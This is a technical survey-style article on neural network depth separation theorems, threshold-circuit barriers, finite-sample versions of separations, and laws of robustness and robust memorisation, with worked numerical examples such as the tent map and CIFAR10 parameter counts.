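Daniely (2017) proved a separation for bounded inputs. Each input is a pair of vectors x and x′, drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, and the target is sin(πd³⟨x, x′⟩). A depth-3 network of polynomial size can approximate this target to any constant accuracy, while depth-2 networks whose weights are at most exponential in d need at least on the order of 2^(c·d·log d) units for some positive constant c. The proof uses spherical harmonics, polynomials that play the role of waves on a sphere. More generally, Daniely showed that a function of ⟨x, x′⟩ is hard for depth-2 networks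 to approximate whenever it is far from every low-degree polynomial.

*Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure* (Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira, 2026) extends this strategy to the standard Gaussian distribution, where the coordinates of x are independent normal variables. The target function is sin(4π√d·‖x‖²), where ‖x‖ is the length of x. At a typical input with d = 100, the function's slope can reach about 2,500.

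They split functions into components of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, using Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. Since the target is radial, only the part of a ridge that survives averaging over all rotations can help to approximate it. For the component of even degree n, this averaging multiplies the root-mean-square size by √Kₙ, where

Kₙ = (1·3·5·…·(n − 1)) / (d·(d + 2)·…·(d + n − 2))

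is the average nth power of one coordinate of a random unit vector. Components of odd degree vanish. For n = d = 100, √Kₙ is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and it is smaller still for higher degrees.

The part of the target with degree d or more has some size A that does not shrink as d grows. For the squared error to be at most A²/2, the corresponding part of the ridges' sum must have size at least 0.29A. If each of the r ridges has a root-mean-square output of at most M, that size is at most r·M·√K_d, so r must be at least A/(4M√K_d). Bortolotto and colleagues use the estimate K_d ≤ 2^(−d/2) and obtain a bound of order 2^(d/4)/M. The formula for Kₙ gives K_d = 2^(1−d) exactly, so the same argument proves a stronger bound of order 2^(d/2)/M.

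The weights are limited because the bound has M in its denominator. If units could have outputs of size 2^(d/2), the bound would allow a network with only a few of them. A Gaussian blur has no sharp edge, so each ridge has a small component at every frequency, which large weights can amplify. This does not show that a small network with huge weights would succeed.

With weights limited to order d + log(1/ε), a depth-3 network with width of order d^(5/2)·(d + log(1/ε))/ε approximates the target with root-mean-square error ε. Under the same weight limit, for any ε below some constant, a depth-2 network needs width of order at least 2^(d/4)/(d + log(1/ε))². Bortolotto and colleagues verified all their theorems with the proof checker Lean.

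### Gentle targets are cheap on the cube

All three of these targets oscillate faster as d grows, which on some distributions is necessary for a separation. Hsu and colleagues showed in 2021 that if the inputs are uniform on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ and the Lipschitz constant of the target does not grow with d, then a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate the target to any fixed accuracy. *Every Layer Counts* cites this result to emphasize how much a separation depends on the distribution.

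A short calculation with frequencies explains it. Any Lipschitz function on the cube is a combination of products of cosines, one factor cos(πkᵢ(xᵢ + 1)/2) for each coordinate, where the kᵢ are whole numbers. Write aₖ for the coefficient of a product, scaled so that the aₖ² add up to the mean square of the function. If the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, then

(π²/4)·Σ (k₁² + … + k_d²)·aₖ² ≤ 1,

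since the left side is the mean squared length of the gradient. Dropping every product with k₁² + … + k_d² of 5 or more therefore costs a squared error of at most 4/(5π²), or about 0.08. The best constant can have a squared error of up to 0.41 by the same inequality.

The products that remain involve at most four coordinates each, and there are about 4.1 million of them when d = 100. Each product is a sum of at most eight ridge functions, and a depth-2 network can approximate each ridge with a few units, so the total number of units grows like d⁴. For a squared error of δ, the exponent of d is about 0.4/δ, so the width is polynomial in d only if δ is fixed.

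On the uniform cube, then, separating depths 2 and 3 at constant accuracy requires a target that gets steeper as d grows. Some other distributions allow gentler targets. In 2025, Safran, Reichman and Valiant proved a constant-accuracy separation for a target with a constant Lipschitz constant, using a distribution on the unit ball and assuming that the depth-2 network's weights are at most exponential in d.

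### One more layer at any depth

The proofs so far rely on a depth-2 network being a sum of ridges, which is no longer true once there is a second hidden layer. For ten years after Eldan and Shamir's result, nobody had an exponential separation between two fixed depths when the smaller was 3 or more. *Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) proved one for every pair of consecutive depths. For every k ≥ 2, there is a target with values between 0 and 1 and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 that a network of depth k + 1 and width of order d⁴ computes exactly. Every network of depth k and width at most 2ᵈ/(2d(k − 1)) has a squared error of at least 1/24 on this target, whatever its weights.

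The proof is geometric and uses induction. It starts with the function max(1 − |u₁|, 0) on the cube (−1, 1)ᵈ, where u₁ is the first coordinate. The best affine approximation to this function is the constant ½, which has a squared error of 1/12.

Each step of the induction then places 2ᵈ small copies of the current target near the corners of a larger cube. To represent them, the deeper network needs only one extra hidden layer of order d⁴ units, which maps every small cube back onto the original one.

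A shallower network gains much less from its first hidden layer. Each unit in that layer bends only along one hyperplane. If no hyperplane meets more than d of the small cubes, a layer of w units can bend on at most w·d of them. On every other cube, each unit is either off or linear throughout, so the first layer merges into the second. What is left is a network with one layer fewer that has to approximate the previous target. After k − 1 steps, the squared error is at least

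(1/12)·(1 − w·d/2ᵈ)^(k−1).

With w = 2ᵈ/(2d(k − 1)), this is at least 1/24.

The condition on hyperplanes fails if the copies sit exactly at the corners, because a single face of the large cube contains half of them. Safran shifts each corner slightly, using a layer that computes random parities of the coordinates, so that no hyperplane contains more than d of the shifted corners. By the counts in the proof, the shift takes roughly 11d⁴ units. For k = 2, the lower bound on the width of the shallower network exceeds this number once d reaches about 30.

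To keep a hyperplane from meeting more than d of the cubes, the cubes must also be extremely small, with sides of length 2^(−O(d³)), so a full copy of the target inside one is extremely steep. Safran stretches the input until the Lipschitz constant falls to 1, which moves the cubes to a distance of about 2^(cd³) from the origin, for some constant c. For d = 30, d³ is 27,000, while the largest number in standard 64-bit floating point is about 2^1,024. Rescaling can shift this exponential factor between the distance of the inputs, the steepness of the target and the accuracy required, but cannot remove it.

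Even so, the case k = 2 settled whether depth 3 can be exponentially better than depth 2 on bounded inputs when the weights are unrestricted, a question open since 2019.

| Separation | Depths | Inputs | Weights of the shallower network | Lipschitz constant of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldan and Shamir | 3 and 2 | Heavy-tailed | Any | Polynomial in d |
| Daniely | 3 and 2 | Pairs of unit vectors | At most exponential | Polynomial in d |
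| Bortolotto and colleagues | 3 and 2 | Gaussian | Of order d + log(1/ε) | Polynomial in d at typical inputs |
| *Every Layer Counts* | k + 1 and k | Cubes at exponential distance | Any | At most 1 |

### The barrier from threshold circuits

For most depths, proving a hierarchy without exponential scales would settle old problems about threshold circuits, which are networks of threshold units whose inputs are bits. Vardi and Shamir showed this in 2020 for bounded and suitably regular targets, on distributions that put almost all inputs within a polynomial distance of the origin. Under these conditions, for k at least 4, if some larger constant depth is exponentially better than depth k for ReLU networks, then some larger constant depth is better than depth k − 2 for threshold circuits.

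Little is known about even the shallowest of these circuits. A standard hard function is the inner product mod 2, which takes two strings of bits and gives the parity of the number of positions where both have a 1. Small depth-3 circuits compute it, but depth-2 circuits need exponentially many gates if the weights in either layer are integers of polynomial size. If the weights in both layers are unrestricted, the best lower bound on the size of a depth-2 circuit for any such function is of order n^2.5, up to logarithmic factors, according to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026). For depth 3, no superpolynomial lower bound is known, even for weights of polynomial size.

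A regular ReLU separation from depth 4 would therefore solve the depth-2 problem with free weights, and one from depth 5 would separate circuits of depth 3 from deeper ones. From depth 6 on, there is a further obstacle. Razborov and Rudich showed that a broad class of arguments cannot prove superpolynomial lower bounds for circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions. This class includes most known techniques for circuit lower bounds, and threshold circuits of depth 4 appear able to compute such functions.

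The barrier does not apply to Eldan and Shamir's theorem, because its shallower network has depth 2, or to Safran's hierarchy, because none of its inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin. A separation of depth 4 from depth 3 at moderate scale would have no known consequences for circuits, and Safran proposes it as the natural next step.

### Exact separation at moderate scale

If the shallower network has to match the target exactly, a target with a moderate Lipschitz constant is enough to separate the two depths. *Every Layer Counts* gives a target with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2√d that a depth-4 network computes with three hidden layers of order d⁴, 2d and 1 units. Any depth-3 network that equals this target throughout the cube (−1, 1)ᵈ needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units in its first hidden layer, or about 18 million for d = 30.

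The proof builds on the function max(0, x, y), which no depth-2 ReLU network can compute at any width. This function bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin. A depth-2 ReLU network bends along whole lines, by the same amount on both sides of any crossing, so it cannot match the function in any neighbourhood of the origin, however small.

Safran's target has 2^(d−1) points around which some two-dimensional slice looks like max(0, x, y). If no first-layer unit of a depth-3 network bends at such a point, the first layer is linear nearby, so the network has only depth 2 there and cannot represent max(0, x, y). Some first-layer unit must therefore bend at each of these points. Each unit bends along one hyperplane, and no hyperplane contains more than d of the points, so the first layer needs at least 2^(d−1)/d units. The result gives no lower bound on the error of a smaller network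 that approximates the target.

### The maximum of many numbers

The maximum of n numbers has long been the main test case for exact computation. A network can compute it as a tournament, keeping the larger number of each pair in every round. This takes log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. In 2021 Hertrich, Basu and colleagues conjectured that no network with fewer hidden layers could do it. Bakaev and colleagues disproved this by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, and in July 2026 *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* used a computer search to extend the construction to twelve numbers.

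Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (October 2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers, or depth 3, are enough for any n. They developed their two proofs with substantial help from AI models, one of which also wrote a Lean formalisation of the second. Every continuous piecewise linear function of n variables is a finite sum of maxima of n + 1 affine functions, with plus or minus signs. Depth-3 networks can therefore exactly compute every function that deeper ReLU networks can. Beyond depth 3, all separations between ReLU networks concern the number of units or the size of the weights.

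The depth required also depends on the kind of weights allowed. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved that computing the maximum of n numbers with integer weights does require log₂ n hidden layers. Brunck and colleagues note that a network with two hidden layers must divide by every prime up to about √n, so its weights need on the order of √n bits. *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* (Cheng, 2026) finds that, for six numbers, two hidden layers with integer weights can compute twice the maximum but not the maximum itself.

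The known depth-3 networks are also very large. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) explicitly constructs one with hidden layers of width order n² and 2^(O(n·log n)). For ten numbers, the formulas give 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, while a tournament needs 31 units in four hidden layers. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) gives the best known lower bound for the maximum at depth 3, which is quadratic in n. It is unknown whether the required size is closer to n² or to an exponential.

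## When a separation shows up on a finite sample

A shallow network can fit a small sample from a hard target perfectly and still have a large population error. Once the sample size is well above the VC dimension of the shallow class, training error is close to population error, so no network in the class fits even the sample.

### From population error to training error

Suppose the target g labels every input 0 or 1, and every depth-2 ReLU network of width w mislabels at least a fraction ε of fresh inputs. Let P be the probability that at least one of these networks labels all n randomly drawn inputs correctly.

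For a single network chosen in advance, that probability is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The class contains infinitely many networks, so we compare them on a second set of n draws. If εn is at least 8, a network that mislabels a share ε of all inputs mislabels at least εn/2 of the draws in the second set with probability at least ½. So with probability at least P/2, some network makes no errors on the first set and at least εn/2 on the second.

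Now pair each draw in the first set with one in the second, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. All 2n draws are independent, so swapping does not change their distribution. For any one labelling of the 2n points, the probability that all its errors land in the second set is at most 2^(−εn/2). If the networks can produce K labellings of 2n points, then

P ≤ 2K·2^(−εn/2).

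For depth 2, the counting bound of Bartlett and colleagues puts log₂ K at roughly 2wd·log₂(44n) or less. P is therefore tiny once n is well above (4wd/ε)·log₂(44n). Solving for w, a depth-2 network that fits n draws needs at least about

εn / (4d·log₂(44n))

units, up to the exponential width at which the separation stops. In the other direction, the construction of Bubeck and colleagues fits n points in general position with about 4n/d units.

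With d = 100, ε = ¼ and a million draws, the lower bound is about 25 units and the upper bound is 40,000. The constants are far apart, but both bounds grow in proportion to n, apart from the logarithm. The deep network that computes g stays the same size as n grows and has zero error on every sample, so the argument does not need uniform convergence for deep networks.

### Twenty tents and a thousand points

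For a sawtooth target, we can replace these loose constants with exact counts. Suppose the target is T²⁰, the tent map composed 20 times, and we draw 1,000 inputs uniformly between 0 and 1. An input is in class 1 if T²⁰ is at least ½ there. By the memorisation theorem, a depth-2 network with 1,000 units and 2,001 weights can output the exact value of T²⁰ at all 1,000 points.

Between 0 and 1, the graph of T²⁰ has 1,048,576 line segments, and each crosses the level ½ once, so the target's class is constant on 1,048,577 intervals. The output of the shallow network has at most 1,001 linear pieces, so its class is constant on at most 1,002 intervals. By the crossing count in Telgarsky's 2016 paper, the network is wrong throughout at least

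½ × (1,048,577 − 2 × 1,002) ≈ 523,287

of the target's intervals. Apart from two half-length intervals at the ends, these are equally long, so the network errs on at least 49.9% of the inputs between 0 and 1. The same count applied to its correct answers shows that it is also right on at least 49.9%. With zero training error, it does no better on fresh inputs than a coin toss.

A ReLU network with 60 units in 20 hidden layers computes the target exactly. The sample does not reveal this difference, because about 1,000 segments of the target lie between neighboring sample points.

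### Raising the number of draws

The shallow network has to change class wherever neighbouring draws have different labels. For n uniform draws, the expected number of such changes is close to

2²⁰·tanh(n/2²¹).

The number of class changes between neighboring sample points is about n/2 while n is far below a million, and it levels off at 2²⁰, the number of class changes in the target itself. A depth-2 network needs about one unit per change, so the 1,000-unit network starts to fail at around 2,000 draws.

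We can also estimate its training error. Each tent in the target is 2⁻¹⁹ wide and has class 1 on its middle half, so a draw's label is still a fair coin toss once we know which tent the draw falls in. If we go through the sample from left to right, adding 1 for each label 1 and subtracting 1 for each label 0, the running total is therefore very nearly a random walk. The best classifier with a limited number of class changes follows the large swings of this walk and ignores those smaller than some size h. Its stretches of constant class contain h(h + 1) draws on average, with 2h more right than wrong. The training error is then ½ − 1/(h + 1), where h(h + 1) is n divided by the 1,002 available stretches.

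| Draws | Depth-2 units needed to fit every label | Lowest training error with 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 465,000 | 47% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,048,000 | 49% |

The shallow network has 1,000 units and a population error of at least 49.9% in every row, while the deep network has 60 units and makes no errors. For large n, the gap between the shallow network's training error and ½ is close to √(1,002/n). VC theory predicts that the gap closes at this rate, since 1,002 is the VC dimension of classifiers with at most 1,001 changes of class.

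Fitting the exact values of T²⁰ takes more units than fitting the classes, but the memorisation theorem never requires more than n.

### Exponential in what?

Zhang and colleagues dismiss this kind of transfer, arguing that uniform convergence would need a sample size "exponential in the depth of the network". They give no reference or derivation for this claim, and whether it holds depends on which bound they meant and on what one needs to learn from the sample.

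The transfer argument needs uniform convergence only for the shallow class, whose depth is 2 however deep the other network is. Even for deep classes, the VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only about linearly with depth for a given number of parameters. Telgarsky's 2016 bound, which also covers gates that multiply, is at most quadratic in depth, apart from logarithms, because it multiplies p(l + 1) by an expression containing l·ln β, where p is the number of parameters, l the number of layers and β the degree of the gates. Telgarsky's 2015 note cites an earlier polynomial bound from a 1999 textbook, of order m⁸l² for l layers of m units. For the deep architecture in the example, with 20 hidden layers of three units, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues gives a VC dimension of at most about 43,000.

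Other bounds depend on the size of the weights and ignore the number of units. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, proved one that does grow exponentially with depth. Measure each layer by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For inputs of length at most 1 and a network of depth L, the bound on the generalisation gap is of order

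2^(L−1) × (product of the layer norms) / √n,

so the sample size it requires grows like 4ᴸ even if every layer has norm 1. Zhang and colleagues cite this paper elsewhere, and it may be what they had in mind.

The factor 2^(L−1) comes from the method of proof. Neyshabur and colleagues remove one layer at a time, and each removal multiplies the bound by 2. In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) do the same inside a logarithm, where the factors add instead of multiplying, and this replaces 2^(L−1) with a factor of order √L. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines the bound further, often leaving no explicit dependence on depth.

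The product of the norms remains, and Golowich and colleagues prove that some dependence on it is generally inevitable. If each of the L layers has norm 2 or more, the product is at least 2ᴸ. Neyshabur and colleagues also prove that networks with a fixed limit μ on their total weight need a sample of at least order μ^(L/2), up to a logarithmic factor.

The norm-based bounds are useless in the tent example. A ReLU network can be no steeper than the product of its layer norms, so any network that computes T²⁰ has a product of at least 2²⁰. The bound stays above 1 until n reaches 2⁴⁰, about a trillion draws, even if we drop every factor that depends on depth. Including the factor 2^(L−1), with depth L = 21, raises that threshold to 2⁸⁰. But these are upper bounds on how much data is needed, and the VC bound shows that far less is enough.

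The product is large because the target is steep, and a depth-2 network that computes T²⁰ also needs a product of at least 2²⁰. Depth alone does not increase the sample complexity. Golowich and colleagues give the example of a chain of single ReLU units, one per layer, which computes the same functions as one unit and has the same sample complexity at any length. For the shallow class in the transfer argument, the factor 2^(L−1) is 2.

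The claim is correct in one sense. A sample must include points from nearly all of the target's million segments to show the full size of the gap in the example. The expected number of label changes is half its maximum at 1.15 million draws, and it takes about 15 million draws to land in every segment at least once. With k tents, the number of draws needed is on the order of 2ᵏ, which is exponential in the depth of the deep network.

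A depth-2 network with n units fits any n points, so a sample smaller than the exponential width in a separation theorem cannot rule out all the networks that the theorem rules out. In theorems such as Eldan and Shamir's, the depths are fixed at 2 and 3, and this width is exponential in the input dimension d. But ruling out only shallow networks of polynomial width, say d², takes about d³ draws by the transfer argument, up to constants and logarithms.

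So the claim is right about exposing the whole gap but wrong about exposing the failure of a shallow network of a given size. Both sample sizes in the example are realistic. ImageNet, one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, has 1,281,167 training images. With that many draws from the tent target, a depth-2 network with 1,000 units would mislabel at least about 47% of its training set, while one with about 571,000 units could fit all of it.

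Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in networks with more parameters than data points. Their practical conclusion holds in that regime, because the VC dimension is at least comparable to n and uniform convergence gives no useful guarantee. The separation does not show up because the shallow network is wide relative to the sample, regardless of the deep network's depth.

### Squared error and rare inputs

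The transfer argument uses the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, so each input adds at most one. *Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning* (Wu, 2019) states the equivalence between finite VC dimension and uniform convergence for this loss. The bound for finite classes in the University of Washington's *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning* also assumes a bounded loss. Many separation theorems instead give a lower bound on the average squared error, and squared error has no upper limit when the weights are unrestricted.

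Suppose a network equals the target everywhere except on one input in a million, where it is off by 1,000. Its expected squared error is 1. But a sample of 10,000 draws has a 99% chance of missing the bad inputs, in which case the training error is zero. A lower bound of 1 on the expected squared error is therefore compatible with a perfect fit on almost every sample of this size.

This problem could affect Eldan and Shamir's theorem, because a network with very large weights could have all of its error in the distribution's heavy tail. For d = 100, the chance that any of 10,000 draws has length above two million is about 1%. If a small depth-2 network matched the target out to that length and then diverged, it would satisfy the lower bound and still fit most samples of 10,000 points. Nobody has shown that such a network exists, but the theorem does not rule it out.

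Clipping the network's output to the range of the target, from −2 to 2, makes the loss bounded and never increases the error at any input, but the lower bound for depth 2 no longer applies to the clipped network. Clipping requires two more ReLU units that read the output, and these form a second hidden layer, so the clipped network has depth 3.

Limiting the weights does work when the inputs are bounded. Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, use inputs from the unit ball in 4d dimensions. Half of the coordinates encode two strings of d bits, scaled down and slightly blurred, and the other half keep the encoded points well apart. The target is the inner product mod 2 of the two strings. A depth-3 ReLU network of width 2d computes it exactly. A depth-2 network with weights of at most C has an expected squared error above 1/400 unless its width is at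 least an exponential in d, divided by a polynomial in C.

In this setting, a depth-2 network with w units outputs at most about w·C²·(2√d + 1). If w and C are polynomial in d, so is the largest possible loss, and polynomially many draws are enough to bring the training error close to the population error. That training error may still be small, since the bound of 1/400 is far below the ¼ that a constant output of ½ achieves. Safran and colleagues say that their method can raise the bound to nearly 1/16.

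*Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks (2024)* limits the norm of the weights instead of the width and measures the separation in samples. For some families of functions, depth-3 networks can learn from a number of samples polynomial in d, while depth-2 networks need exponentially many. In this setting, any function that is easy to learn at depth 2 is also easy to learn at depth 3.

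With unrestricted weights, a separation still shows up on a finite sample if the error is spread over many inputs. The hierarchy in *Every Layer Counts* has this property. Its target for separating depth 3 from depth 2 has the same tent in each of 2ᵈ cubes, and a depth-2 network of width w is affine on all but at most w·d of them. An affine function can match one side of a tent, but then it is wrong on most of the other side. A short calculation shows that any affine function differs from the tent by at least 0.1 on at least 44% of the cube.

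For d = 30 and w = 1,000, the network is affine on all but 30,000 of about a billion cubes, so it is off by at least 0.1 on about 44% of all inputs, however large its weights are. Being off by at least 0.1 is a 0-1 error with thresholds that vary from point to point, and the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues cover such thresholds too. By the transfer argument, nine million draws are then enough to make it very unlikely that any such network comes within 0.1 of the target at every sample point. The number of draws actually needed is probably far smaller, since the network has only 32,000 parameters.

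## Fitting the sample while controlling the function between the points

The two-layer network with 2n + d weights fits any labels, but its output can vary widely between neighbouring points. In many uses the output should also change slowly, or at least the network should keep the right class in a small neighbourhood of each sample point. Both requirements raise the number of parameters needed.

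### The price of smoothness

In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke proved a "universal law of robustness". Take n examples whose labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of variance σ², and a class of functions with p parameters. With high probability over the sample, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

ε·√(nd/p),

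up to logarithmic factors. A bounded Lipschitz constant therefore takes about n·d parameters.

The theorem needs some noise in the labels. It also needs parameters of at most polynomial size, which excludes the constructions that pack hundreds of digits into one weight. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that every function f with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average. For some constant c and every t ≥ 0,

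P(|f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·e^(−dt²/(2cL²)).

Gaussian inputs scaled to a length of about 1 satisfy this with c = 1. In 3,072 dimensions, a function with L = 1 then differs from its average by more than 0.1 on fewer than one input in two million.

The proof splits each label yᵢ into the average label at xᵢ, g(xᵢ), and the noise zᵢ = yᵢ − g(xᵢ). The squared error of f at point i is then (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ) − zᵢ)². The average of zᵢ² is close to σ², so the average squared error can be as low as σ² − ε only if the average of zᵢ·(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)) is at least about ε/2. The function g does not depend on the noise, so the average of zᵢ·g(xᵢ) is close to zero, and f must therefore correlate with the noise.

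A single L-Lipschitz function chosen in advance is very unlikely to fit the noise. By isoperimetry, f(xᵢ) varies only by about L/√d around its average, so the chance that the n noise terms line up with it is at most about e^(−C·ndε²/L²), where C is a constant. A class with p parameters of limited size contains, at any useful precision, about e^(p·log) different functions, where "log" stands for a logarithmic factor. One of them can fit the noise only if p·log is at least of order ndε²/L², and solving for L gives the law. Without the limit on L, f(xᵢ) can vary by about 1, so the factor d disappears and the same argument shows only that about n parameters are needed.

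### The count for CIFAR10

The full CIFAR10 images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so n = 50,000, d = 3,072 and n·d is 153.6 million. The two-layer network that only has to fit the sample needs 103,072 weights, about 1,500 times fewer than n·d. An ordinary fully connected two-layer network with one unit per image has 153.7 million parameters, almost exactly n·d.

A network of that size can indeed be smooth. If the inputs are random vectors of length 1, take

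f(x) = y₁·max(2⟨x₁, x⟩ − 1, 0) + … + yₙ·max(2⟨xₙ, x⟩ − 1, 0).

Among 50,000 random directions in 3,072 dimensions, all pairs usually have inner products below 0.12. At xᵢ, unit i therefore outputs 1 and all the others are off, so the network fits every label. At most six units can be on at any point of the unit ball, and the slope there never exceeds about 6.2. The network that uses only one direction of the input also fits these points, but with random labels of ±1 its slope typically reaches tens of billions between points that are very close together along that direction. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) gives a similar smooth construction with 2n units.

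The law describes how the requirement grows, but its provable constants are weak. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with a lower bound of (ε/512)·√(nd/Q), where Q is at least 3.9 times the number of parameters. For CIFAR10's n and d, with ε = 1, the bound exceeds 1 only for classes with fewer than about 150 parameters, which are far too small to fit 50,000 noisy labels with weights of ordinary size.

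### How far the law extends

At depth 3, the limit on parameter size is necessary, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed networks with unlimited weights that violate the law. At depth 2, Shmalo proved the law for arbitrary weights, up to one logarithmic factor, when the inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere. The result covers ReLU and all other continuous piecewise linear activations.

Shmalo first merges units that bend along the same hyperplane. At a typical point of a hyperplane, only one merged unit bends, so the slope jumps there by exactly that unit's coefficient. An L-Lipschitz function has slope between −L and L, so no coefficient can exceed 2L, however large the original weights were. The class again contains a limited number of distinguishable functions, so the counting argument applies.

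The isoperimetry assumption is harder to remove. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers arbitrary inputs in a bounded region, with a lower bound of order ε·n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. For CIFAR10, n^(1/d) is 50,000^(1/3,072), or 1.004, so this bound gives almost no information about images. Peter allows distributions with thicker, exponential tails and recovers the original bound as long as Q is at most 61n. For larger classes the bound is weaker, and the number of parameters it requires for a bounded Lipschitz constant falls from order n·d to order n·√d, or 2.8 million for CIFAR10. Peter also gives a distribution for which the weaker bound is the right one, though only for classes with Q above 2²⁸·n.

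For a classifier, the Lipschitz constant of the score is a poor measure of robustness, because rescaling the score changes the constant but not the predicted classes. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove that a classifier from a function class with p ≥ n parameters can have training error below the best achievable population error only if this distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)). Fitting this well with a large distance therefore again requires about n·d parameters. In their experiments on CIFAR10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the distance grew with network width and correlated with test accuracy.

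However, the theorem and the experiments may describe different situations. By isoperimetry, the distance to the boundary is nearly constant. A short calculation shows that if both classes have at least 10% of the inputs, the average distance is at most about 5√(c/d), whatever the size of the network. For d = 3,072 and c = 1, that is 0.09. Larger distances are possible only if the classifier returns one class almost everywhere and the other only in tiny regions around sample points. The theorem extends to mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, where two common classes can lie far apart, but the same limit holds within each component.

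### Robust fitting

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. A network fits a sample robustly with radius δ if it gives every input within δ of a sample point the same class as that point. This is possible only if sample points from different classes are far enough apart.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a ReLU network with about N·d non-zero weights, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly fit any N points with two classes. The proof assumes that points of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that δ is below ε/2.

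One way to reach this count is to compute the squared distance from the input to each stored point of class 1. This distance is a sum of d squares, each of which a deep network can approximate with few parameters by using sawtooth functions. The squared distance is at most δ² if the input is within δ of the stored point. It is above 9δ² if the input is within δ of any point in class 0, because the input is then more than 3δ from the stored point. The network applies a ramp that falls from 1 at δ² to 0 at 9δ². The sum of the ramps over all stored points is at least 1 within δ of any class 1 point and 0 within δ of any class 0 point.

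Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, bound how the number of parameters needed grows with the radius. They express the radius as a ratio ρ, between 0 and 1, of half the smallest distance between differently labelled points. The next table gives their bounds for N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Ratio ρ | Necessary | Sufficient | Sufficient, counting only non-zero weights |
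|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.0036 | 3,400 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 million | 29 billion | 38 million |

For very small ρ, robust memorisation needs no more parameters than ordinary memorisation, which takes order √N, plus d to read the input. The network projects the data to about log N dimensions, divides that space into a grid, and uses the packing construction to store a label for each occupied cell. In the middle row, the network may be wrong on an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball. For large ρ, the bounds are still far apart.

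The lower bound of 2.4 million comes from the first hidden layer. Suppose the sample consists of the origin, in one class, and the d points with a single coordinate equal to 1, in the other. The output of a first layer with m units does not change when the input moves within the (d − m)-dimensional subspace perpendicular to its weights. At least one of the d points lies within √(m/d) of this subspace. If ρ is larger than √(m/d), the first layer has the same output for some input in that point's ball and some input in the origin's ball, so the network cannot classify both correctly. The width must therefore be at least ρ²d, and since each unit has d weights, the first layer must have at least ρ²d² weights.

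*Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* (Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2025) shows that for networks of constant width k, such as the packing network of width 12, the guaranteed radius relative to the separation must shrink at least as fast as N^(−2/k). A width of order log N is enough to keep this ratio independent of N. The constant in the proven bound is so large that at width 12 the bound restricts the radius only above about 10²² points.

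### From the sample to fresh inputs

Adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training data, can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR10 training set and still leave a large robust error on test images. Li and colleagues explain this with a second theorem, which shows that even if a hyperplane separates the two classes, the robust population error can stay above a constant unless the number of network parameters is exponential in d.

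The proof places a grid of K^(d−1) points on the plane where the last coordinate is ½, with K about 1/(2ε). Each point then moves a tiny distance up or down, and the points above the plane form one class and those below it the other. A rule that checks whether the last coordinate is above ½ classifies every point correctly with d + 1 parameters, but its robust error is 100%, because a tiny perturbation can move any point across the plane.

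A robust classifier must also give the right class at the original grid point, since that point lies within the allowed radius. The up and down moves are arbitrary, so the classifiers for all the choices must together produce every labelling of K^(d−1) points. If M parameters were enough for each choice, one network architecture with order M³ parameters could represent all these classifiers, and its VC dimension would be at most about M⁶. M must therefore be at least of order K^((d−1)/6). For K = 5 and d = 100 this is about 3 × 10¹¹. Li and colleagues extend the argument to classifiers that may misclassify a tenth of the points. The bound holds for every model whose VC dimension is polynomial in its number of parameters, so extra depth does not help.

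The finite-sample bound implies that networks with more than about N·d parameters can have zero robust training error. For some distributions, however, the function-space bound implies that none of these networks has low robust population error unless it has exponentially many parameters.

Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, not the training algorithm, causes the gap seen in practice. Their example does not isolate that cause, because networks of unlimited size also fail on it. If coin tosses decide the moves, a sample gives no information about grid points it does not include, and the trained network is right at each of those with probability ½. With K = 5 and d = 100 there are about 10⁶⁹ grid points, so the robust error would be close to 50% for any sample anyone could collect. Lack of data is a plausible cause in less extreme cases as well. Schmidt and colleagues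 showed in 2018 that robust learning can need on the order of √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, even for a mixture of Gaussians.

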